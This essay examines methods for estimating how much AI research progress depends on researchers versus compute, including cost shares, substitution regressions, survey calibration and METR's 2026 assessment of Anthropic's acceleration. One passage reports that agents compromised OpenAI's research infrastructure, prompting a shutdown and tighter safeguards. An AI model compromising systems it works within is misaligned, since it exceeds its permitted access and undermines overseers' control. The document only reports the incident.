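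When growth is steady, the long-run return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Here that is log 3 ÷ log 3, or 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Because the two inputs to research effort grow at the same rate, Cunningham and colleagues can calculate this return without knowing how much each input contributes. For the same reason, they can't work out each input's contribution from these figures.

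Comparing teams within a lab avoids the shared trend but introduces favouritism, because managers give promising projects more people and chips. If a team with an unusually good idea gets twice the compute and makes three times the progress, some of that progress came from the idea. Someone who simply compared the teams would credit all the progress to the compute, or to the new staff who arrived at the same time.

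Results also arrive late, and the delay varies. A constant delay would do little harm while inputs grow steadily, since it would only shift the whole record by a few months. But a fix to the training code may improve results within a week, while a new model design may have to wait a year for the next large training run. In a lab whose compute triples every year, dating a result six months too late matches it with 1.7 times as much compute as the team had when it did the work.

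Companies also keep their most useful records secret from outsiders. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What a lab's spending reveals

The cost-share method avoids measuring progress at all. It infers the elasticities from what a lab chooses to buy, in four steps:

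1. Assume the lab wants a certain pace of progress, R, at the lowest cost. It hires labour L at wage w and rents compute C at price r.
2. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on labour adds as much to the pace as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the lab could move money from one to the other and get the same progress for less. Call this gain per dollar m.
3. One more unit of labour costs w, so it adds m × w to the pace. The elasticity is this gain multiplied by L ÷ R, which makes it m × wL ÷ R for labour and, in the same way, m × rC ÷ R for compute.
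4. Since m and R are the same in both, the two elasticities are in the same proportion as wL and rC, the amounts the lab spends on each.

With constant returns to scale, the elasticities add up to 1, so each equals that input's share of spending. A lab that spends $300 million on researchers and $700 million on experimental compute would then have elasticities of 0.3 and 0.7, and its managers should answer about 1.23 to part A and 1.62 to part B. With other returns, the forecaster multiplies each share by ν, the returns to scale.

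If the lab is mistaken about what makes research go faster, the shares reflect its beliefs rather than the true elasticities. If both true elasticities were 0.5, the lab in the example would unknowingly get 2.3 times as much progress from its last dollar of salaries as from its last dollar of compute. Its managers' survey answers might still match its spending, because both would come from the same mistake.

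When a lab can't buy as much compute as it wants, compute is worth more to it than the price, so its spending understates the compute elasticity. If the lab in the example would willingly pay double for more chips, the forecaster should count its compute at $1.4 billion, which raises the compute elasticity from 0.7 to 0.82. Similarly, if a lab can't find enough good researchers, its salaries understate the labour elasticity. If a lab reserved its chips two years ago on a long contract, its spending reflects what it believed then.

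Cunningham and colleagues collected what outsiders have been able to estimate about how companies divide their spending:

| Quantity | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' salaries | Published in 2024 | About a third of the cost of training models |
| OpenAI's compute for research and development | 2024 | 90 per cent for experiments, 10 per cent for final training runs |
| Compute for AI agents that do research, as a share of research spending | – | No data |

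These figures don't give a reliable cost share. As a rough estimate, if salaries are a third of the total, compute is the rest, and 90 per cent of that compute goes to experiments, labour's share of research spending is 0.36. But Whitfill and Wu use a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. With the same salary share, that ratio makes labour's share 0.67. The two sources may classify compute as research or training differently, and that classification alone determines whether people or compute seem to matter more.

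### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Spending in a single year can't show how easily people replace compute, but changes over time might. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff and labs respond by spending a larger part of their budget on it, the two are substitutes. If they are complements, that part shrinks, because cheap chips are of little use without more people. Under the constant-elasticity production function, a lab that minimises its costs will follow

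log(compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

so if wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute and labs use a hundred times as much compute per person, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, allowing for lasting differences between the companies. They had to piece the data together:

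- Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff.
- Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- The price of compute was the rent for the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for their speed.
- Training compute came from Epoch AI's estimates for published models. Research compute was simply a third of that, for every company in every year.

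As the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and compute was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

A second model instead uses the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest training runs, which is research compute divided by training compute. When Whitfill and Wu estimated this model by adding training compute to the equation, σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

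The same history can support both answers. In an invented example, wages stay the same over several years while the price of compute falls to a tenth of its starting level. Over the same period, a lab's staff grows fourfold and its research compute grows 1,600-fold. Compute per person has risen 400-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is log 400 ÷ log 10, or 2.6.

Now suppose the lab's largest training run has also grown 1,600-fold. The lab can still afford only as many full-size experiments as before, but has four times as many people, so experiments per person have fallen to a quarter. Each experiment uses 1,600 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 160 times as much, and σ is log 4 ÷ log 160, or 0.27. In the first calculation the lab bought far more of an input that had become cheap, whereas here it kept paying for one that had become very expensive,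 as it would if it couldn't do without it.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest model. Whitfill and Wu assume that labs can learn from smaller experiments, but only if these stay a fixed fraction of the largest model's size. If labs have got better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones, the number of useful experiments has grown in a way that the second model doesn't capture.

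They also ran several checks:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only the variation in relative wages that local wages predict | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 is below 1, while the main estimate is above it. Chance could explain why both the 0.89 and the 1.49 differ from 1. The standard errors are also unreliable because they rest on only four companies, so the evidence for strong substitution is weaker than the main estimate suggests.

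The second model's results look more stable, but the data contain almost no information about its main input. Because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments is the same for every company in every year. The estimate of σ then depends only on how headcount varied with relative wages among observations with similar training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this model could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed.

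They argue for the second model on the grounds that adding training compute to the equation should have made no difference if the first model were correct. That test is also flawed, because any error in a company's training compute appears on both sides of the equation, which by itself would make training compute look important and relative wages look unimportant. Better yearly records of experimental compute would help more than improving the formula.

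### Changing one input at a time

A lab could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing which teams get more staff or compute. Whitfill and Wu plan trials of this kind to estimate σ. The natural design has four groups of teams, which get the usual resources, extra staff, extra compute, or both extras, so the results correspond to parts A to C.

A trial like this could measure the two elasticities much more easily than σ. If the true multipliers are 1.3, 1.5 and 2, as in the earlier example, the third is only 2.6 per cent above the product of the first two. If a typical team's progress again differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6, the lab would need more than 10,000 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting that gap. With tenfold changes, it would need about 90 in each group. No lab would give 180 teams ten times their usual compute, but cutting some teams'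 compute to a tenth for a few weeks gives the same contrast and costs less.

AI labour makes large changes more practical. The lab could give many copies of an agent the same research problem and the same starting code, then vary the agents' time limit and their compute for experiments, each by a factor of ten. If the results vary as much as those of human teams, four groups of 90 runs would be enough. The lab would have to count the chips that run the agents separately from those that run the experiments, or it would increase both inputs at once.

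The main doubt is whether agents respond to extra compute as people do. An agent with poor research judgement may waste a larger budget, and copies of one model may all try the same idea, which would make extra labour look less useful than it is. This difference matters less for a forecast about automated research, where agents do the work. A bigger limitation is that a lab can afford hundreds of runs only on small research problems, which may need less compute than research on its largest models.

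Studying sudden changes in supply costs nothing extra. A new cluster of chips is a poor test if the lab planned for it and hired people to use it. A cluster that opens four months late because of a construction problem is a much better one, since the staff are already there and the delay had nothing to do with how promising their work was. Outages are usually too short to be informative, because a team that loses its chips for three days can write up results and run the experiments the following week. Its progress would hardly change even if compute mattered a great deal.

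OpenAI described two larger disruptions in its September report. It temporarily shut down a training service on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then restored the service with tighter restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply, but the labour available for research fell at the same time because researchers had to rebuild the way they worked. Much of the remaining compute on Astra, OpenAI's newest class of models, went to testing the new safeguards.

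On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra again because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. Astra had therefore been using about a quarter of the chips, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent, which is too small a change to be useful for estimating the compute elasticity.

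OpenAI calls the pattern substitution, meaning that researchers moved chips from one model to another. To learn anything about σ, OpenAI would have to know whether the teams that lost chips kept up their progress by using more labour.

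## Combining survey answers with logged data

Survey answers and logs have almost opposite weaknesses. Managers can consider extra staff separately from extra chips, but they tend to exaggerate what either would achieve. Logs record real progress, but staff and compute grew together in most of them, so their effects are hard to separate. A forecaster can combine the two sources in several ways, and the simplest needs only one reliable number from the logs.

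### Letting the logs fix the total

Suppose a lab's logs show 1.6 times the progress when staff and compute both double. Its managers expect 1.3 times the progress from doubling staff alone and 1.5 times from doubling compute alone. (The lab and its figures are invented, here and in the examples below.) If the two effects multiply, the managers' answers imply 1.95 times the progress from doubling both, which is more than the logs show.

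The forecaster can trust the managers on how much each input matters relative to the other, and trust the logs on the total. Both answers then have to shrink until their product is 1.6. If the managers exaggerate both in the same proportion on a log scale, the calculation is

shrinkage = log 1.6 ÷ log 1.95 = 0.70

corrected multipliers = 1.3^0.70 and 1.5^0.70, or about 1.20 and 1.33

Nothing in these data tests whether the exaggeration really is proportional. Managers who want more chips might exaggerate only the answer about compute, while managers who forget how long experiments take might exaggerate only the answer about staff. The last column of the table assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1:

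| What the managers exaggerate | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in the same proportion | 1.20 | 1.33 | 6.1 |
| Only compute | 1.30 | 1.23 | 13 |
| Only researchers | 1.07 | 1.50 | 1.9 |

All three rows fit the logs equally well, but they differ on which input matters more, and their forecasts for abundant AI labour vary by a factor of seven.

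If a survey also includes part C, σ comes out right even when managers exaggerate the logarithms of all three answers by the same proportion, because σ depends only on the ratios between those logarithms. For example, answers of 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 imply a σ of 0.82 both before and after the correction. The logged total lowers only the returns to scale, from 1 to 0.68, so the speed-up with 900 times the labour falls from 5.3 to 3.1. Rounding can still push σ to the wrong side of 1, and the logged total can't correct that.

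The logged total may also be too low, because improvements usually get harder to find while a lab grows. If progress continued at the same pace, the method would reduce both of the managers' answers to 1. The forecaster therefore needs a total that compares teams working at the same time, or a separate estimate of how much harder the work became.

### Weighting each source by its precision

Sometimes the logs provide their own estimate for a single input, for instance because a new cluster of chips opened late. Suppose the survey puts the compute elasticity at 0.585, with a standard error of 0.25, and the logs put it at 0.30, with a standard error of 0.15. The usual way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by one over its squared standard error:

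- survey: 1 ÷ 0.25² = 16
- logs: 1 ÷ 0.15² = 44

The survey gets 26 per cent of the weight and the logs get 74 per cent, so the combined elasticity is about 0.38. Its standard error is one over the square root of the total weight, or about 0.13. Doubling the compute would then multiply progress by 1.30, with a one-standard-error range of 1.19 to 1.42.

Before averaging the two estimates, the forecaster should check that they could plausibly be measuring the same thing. They differ by 0.285, and the standard error of that difference is 0.29, so chance could easily explain the gap. If the gap were more than twice its standard error, at least one source would probably be biased, and averaging would only hide the problem. The estimates also have to be independent. If managers studied the lab's progress charts before answering, their answers would partly repeat the logs.

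The main weakness is that a survey's standard error covers only random disagreement between respondents. If individual managers' elasticities have a standard deviation of 0.5, four managers give the standard error of 0.25 in the example, and 100 managers give 0.05. But if all 100 forget about failed runs, their average stays as far from the truth as before. The uncertainty about a shared bias has to go into the formula separately:

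standard error² = (spread between managers)² ÷ number of managers + (uncertainty about the shared bias)²

The first term shrinks as more people answer and the second doesn't. With an uncertainty of 0.2 about the shared bias, the combined estimates would be:

| Managers surveyed | Ignoring shared bias | Allowing for shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 ± 0.13 | 0.35 ± 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.39 ± 0.12 |
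| 100 | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 ± 0.005 | 0.40 ± 0.12 |

In the middle column, a large survey far outweighs the logs and looks extremely precise. The last column changes very little after the first 25 managers.

An uncertainty of 0.2 is also a generous assumption about the managers' accuracy, since an error of that size changes the multiplier for a doubling by only 15 per cent. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, which is equivalent to an elasticity error of 0.58 for a doubling. With that much uncertainty, the managers' answers would get only 6 per cent of the weight, however many managers were surveyed. A forecaster who expects answers to be too high should also subtract the likely exaggeration before averaging, but that requires knowing how much this particular group exaggerates.

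### Asking questions the logs can answer

Seed questions can measure that exaggeration. The easiest ones are about facts already in the records, such as how many experiments a team ran last quarter or by what factor its compute grew in a year. The answers show which managers are well informed and whether their ranges are too narrow. But a manager can know how many experiments the team ran and still misjudge what more chips would achieve, just as the programmers predicted which tasks would take long but not how AI would change the time they took.

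For a more relevant seed question, the surveyor can ask managers to predict the effect of a planned change in the company's compute, and record their predictions before the new chips arrive. If the company can't give every team access at once, it can choose the first teams by lottery and compare them with the rest.

Suppose the managers predict 1.5 times the progress on average and the teams actually make 1.25 times the progress. On a log scale, the true effect is then log 1.25 ÷ log 1.5, or 55 per cent, of the predicted one. If the managers also said that twice the researchers would make 1.3 times the progress, the same correction lowers that estimate to 1.3^0.55, or about 1.16.

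That correction assumes that people exaggerate the effect of extra staff as much as the effect of extra chips. Uncertainty in the measured effect also makes the corrected answer uncertain. If the measured effect could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.4, the corrected answer for staff could be anywhere from 1.06 to 1.24. One new cluster also provides only one test of the bias that managers share, however many of them take part.

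The true answer to a seed question should come from the records without much modelling. Estimates of how much AI helps Anthropic's staff show why. The staff reported a fourfold gain, while Kwa derived a gain of about 2.8 from the amount of code they merged, which would mean they exaggerated by a factor of 1.4. But Kwa's figure assumes that AI helps only with coding, and it rises to 3.2 if AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast. AI may also write 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a factor he calls a sketchy estimate from METR's trial. If AI also helps most with unimportant code, the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Depending on the assumptions, the staff exaggerated by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.2.

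Surveying the same people twice, as METR hopes to do, doesn't produce a seed question, which is a question with a known answer used to check respondents' accuracy. Their later reports could match their predictions even if both were too high.

### Weighting managers by their record

With enough seed questions, a surveyor can give more weight to the people who answered them well. The best-known method comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. For each of perhaps ten seed questions, every expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true values fall below the low value, 45 per cent between it and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the high value, and 5 per cent above the high value.

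The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck. To calculate it, the surveyor compares

2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each of the four intervals, and p is the share that should have.

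Suppose two managers each answer ten questions, giving a low, median and high value for each. For the first manager, five true values fall between the low value and the median, and five between the median and the high value, which gives a score of 0.55. The second manager tends to overestimate, so four true values fall below the low value, four between the low value and the median, and two between the median and the high value. This gives a score of 0.006, about 90 times lower.

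Calibration alone would reward someone who gave very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration scores usually differ between experts by much larger factors than information scores do, so they mostly determine how much weight each expert gets. The 80 per cent ranges in the model questionnaire would also work, with target shares of 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent.

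The evidence for the method is fairly good, at least for questions like the seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment*, reanalysed 33 professional studies. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 32 of them when tested on the same questions used to set the weights, which isn't surprising. When they set the weights with 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, Cooke's weights still did better in 26 of the 33. An earlier test by Robert Clemen, on fewer studies, found no clear advantage.

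These tests can cover only questions with known answers, so it is uncertain whether the advantage extends to counterfactual estimates. McKenzie's business owners could presumably have answered factual questions about their own firms, yet their answers did not show who gained most from a grant. The method also can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all managers exaggerate the value of chips, it will give more weight to those who exaggerate least or give the widest ranges, but the weighted answer will still be too high. In a small company, one or two people may get nearly all the weight, so the surveyor should publish the unweighted result as well.

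### Estimating both at once

The most demanding method fits a single model to both the survey and the logs. Transport economists developed it to forecast demand for services that don't exist yet, such as a new railway line. In records of real journeys, the effects of time and price are hard to separate because faster routes often cost more. A survey can offer people any combination of time and price, but they don't always do what they say.

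Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, combined travellers' actual choices with their stated ones. They assumed that travellers trade time against money in the same way in real and imagined choices, but allowed the random part of the choice to be larger in one than in the other. In this type of model, extra noise makes every estimated effect look smaller by the same factor, so a single additional number, called the scale, makes the two data sets comparable. The real choices then set the size of the effects, and the stated choices help to separate one effect from another.

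An AI company could apply this approach almost unchanged to trade-off questions. It would combine managers' answers about giving up chips for a researcher with records of what teams chose when they could request one or the other. For multipliers, the model has two equations:

log(logged pace) = constant + e_L × log(labour) + e_C × log(compute) + error

log(survey multiplier) = k × [e_L × log(change in labour) + e_C × log(change in compute)] + error

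Here e_L and e_C are the elasticities for labour and compute, and k measures exaggeration, equal to 1 if there is none. The two errors have different spreads, which the model estimates from the data. With numerical answers, exaggeration and noise are separate quantities, whereas they are hard to tell apart in yes-or-no choices.

With the earlier invented figures, a logged multiplier of 1.6 for doubling both inputs means that the elasticities add up to 0.68. We treat that total as exact, give each survey elasticity a standard error of 0.25, and add the logged compute elasticity of 0.30 ± 0.15. The best fit has elasticities of about 0.37 for compute and about 0.31 for labour, with k about 1.4. The compute figure lies between the 0.30 from the logs and the 0.41 from shrinking both survey answers equally.

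This method assumes that managers exaggerate the effects of both inputs equally, since the model has only one k. A forecaster could give each input its own k, but would then have to estimate both elasticities from the logs alone, because the survey would add no information. Logged data can help check the assumption, but in the example they are too imprecise to settle it. If the managers exaggerated only the effect of compute, its true elasticity would be 0.30, exactly the logged estimate. If they exaggerated both effects equally, it would be 0.41, which is well within the estimate's margin of error. Only better records of real changes in compute would show which is right.

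### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Nobody appears to have used any of these methods formally inside an AI company. The closest case is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, in which METR used judgement to weigh logged data, interviews and staff surveys.

METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also mentions employee surveys. Anthropic also gave METR the scores of unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

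*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most but not all of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Those who reached this conclusion would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The part of this evidence that outsiders can see is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Using the narrower interval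 in the precision formula would give the benchmark evidence too much weight.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index had understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Some of the benchmarks are also nearly saturated, and Anthropic may have made unusually slow progress before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster.

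Including Anthropic's unreleased models strengthened the case for acceleration. METR dated each one from the day most employees could use it, which placed it on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out the argument that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, which someone could still make from the public models alone. Including the internal models also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in an earlier system card.

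### How much was due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which rules out one rival explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

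This resembles the first method because the total comes from logged scores and the split comes from judgement. But METR split the total between AI and everything else, not between labour and compute. For a forecaster who wants the labour elasticity, the disagreement over AI versus hiring matters less than it seems, because both add research labour. The forecaster would gain more from knowing whether experimental compute had also grown faster than before, which can't be determined from confidence about training compute.

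METR treated informal polls of Anthropic staff as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji on Slack, the company's workplace messaging system, and their average answer was that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Colleagues can normally see one another's emoji on Slack, so the votes may not be independent. A question about speed also tends to give a higher figure than one about value.

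METR (2026) had expressed similar caution in May, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and problems with its framing, and because earlier research had shown that such answers can be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options.

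Some comments people made to METR were more informative than the numbers they gave. One researcher said that staff used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more experiments. This describes how extra labour changes the use of compute, which is what a survey about substitution should measure.

### Do the self-reports fit the logged doubling?

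Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks they fit surprisingly well. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through both better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their usual rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms normally provide half of the progress, they must improve 3 times as fast, and if they provide two-thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
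2. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the labour elasticity is 0.5, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

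The agreement depends heavily on the second step. With a labour elasticity of 0.3, the required gain would be 10 to 39 times, even before the third step. With 0.7, it would be only 2.7 to 4.8 times, and the staff would seem to have exaggerated a lot. The agreement is some evidence that 12 and 0.5 are both about right, but both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Running the calculation backwards gives the elasticity instead. If AI multiplied labour by 12 and made algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, the labour elasticity would be between 0.28 and 0.44. If the true gain in labour was only fourfold, the elasticity would be between 0.50 and 0.79. Allowing for improvements getting harder to find would raise all of these figures. A researcher who overstates the help from AI makes the elasticity look too low, whereas in parts A to C a manager who overstates the progress from twice the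 staff makes it look too high. A company that asked both questions could correct for exaggeration and see whether the two estimates converge.

In April, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as making its staff work four times as fast. Models have improved since then, so a higher figure for October doesn't contradict that view. But the measured doubling surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

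A forecasting model can also combine METR's result with other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted 80 per cent of a doubling as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They kept only the simulations in their AI Futures Model that reached that pace by November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff was February 2027. Extrapolating staff's self-reported uplift instead gave mid-2028, and they warn that the self-reports may be too optimistic.

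Filtering simulations this way avoids choosing weights, but it can leave very few simulations. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive author's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a fast pace. The forecast so comes from a small and unusual minority of simulations, and it relies on METR's rough guess as if it were a measurement. Adding a second condition, an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, made the predictions slower. Lifland and colleagues also investigated which of the model's parameters or assumptions had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

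### Redactions and replies

The most common criticism of the assessment is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside labs one of the biggest unknowns they would like companies to fill in. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding would be important evidence about compute if readers could see the reasons for it.

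Anthropic told METR that the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar argument publicly and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

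Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the size of the effect. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, but thinks Congress should demand to see the full version.

The same evidence can be presented differently. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa writes that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This wording matters because a factor of 2 is part of the threshold for extra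 precautions in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Others may question METR's independence. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities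 and safety.

A survey with seed questions could partly solve the secrecy problem. An outside evaluator could compare managers' predictions with the company's logs and publish only the ratio between them, such as the 55 per cent in the invented example. Competitors would learn almost nothing about the company's methods from that number. Forecasters could use it to correct answers from other labs if managers there exaggerate to a similar degree.
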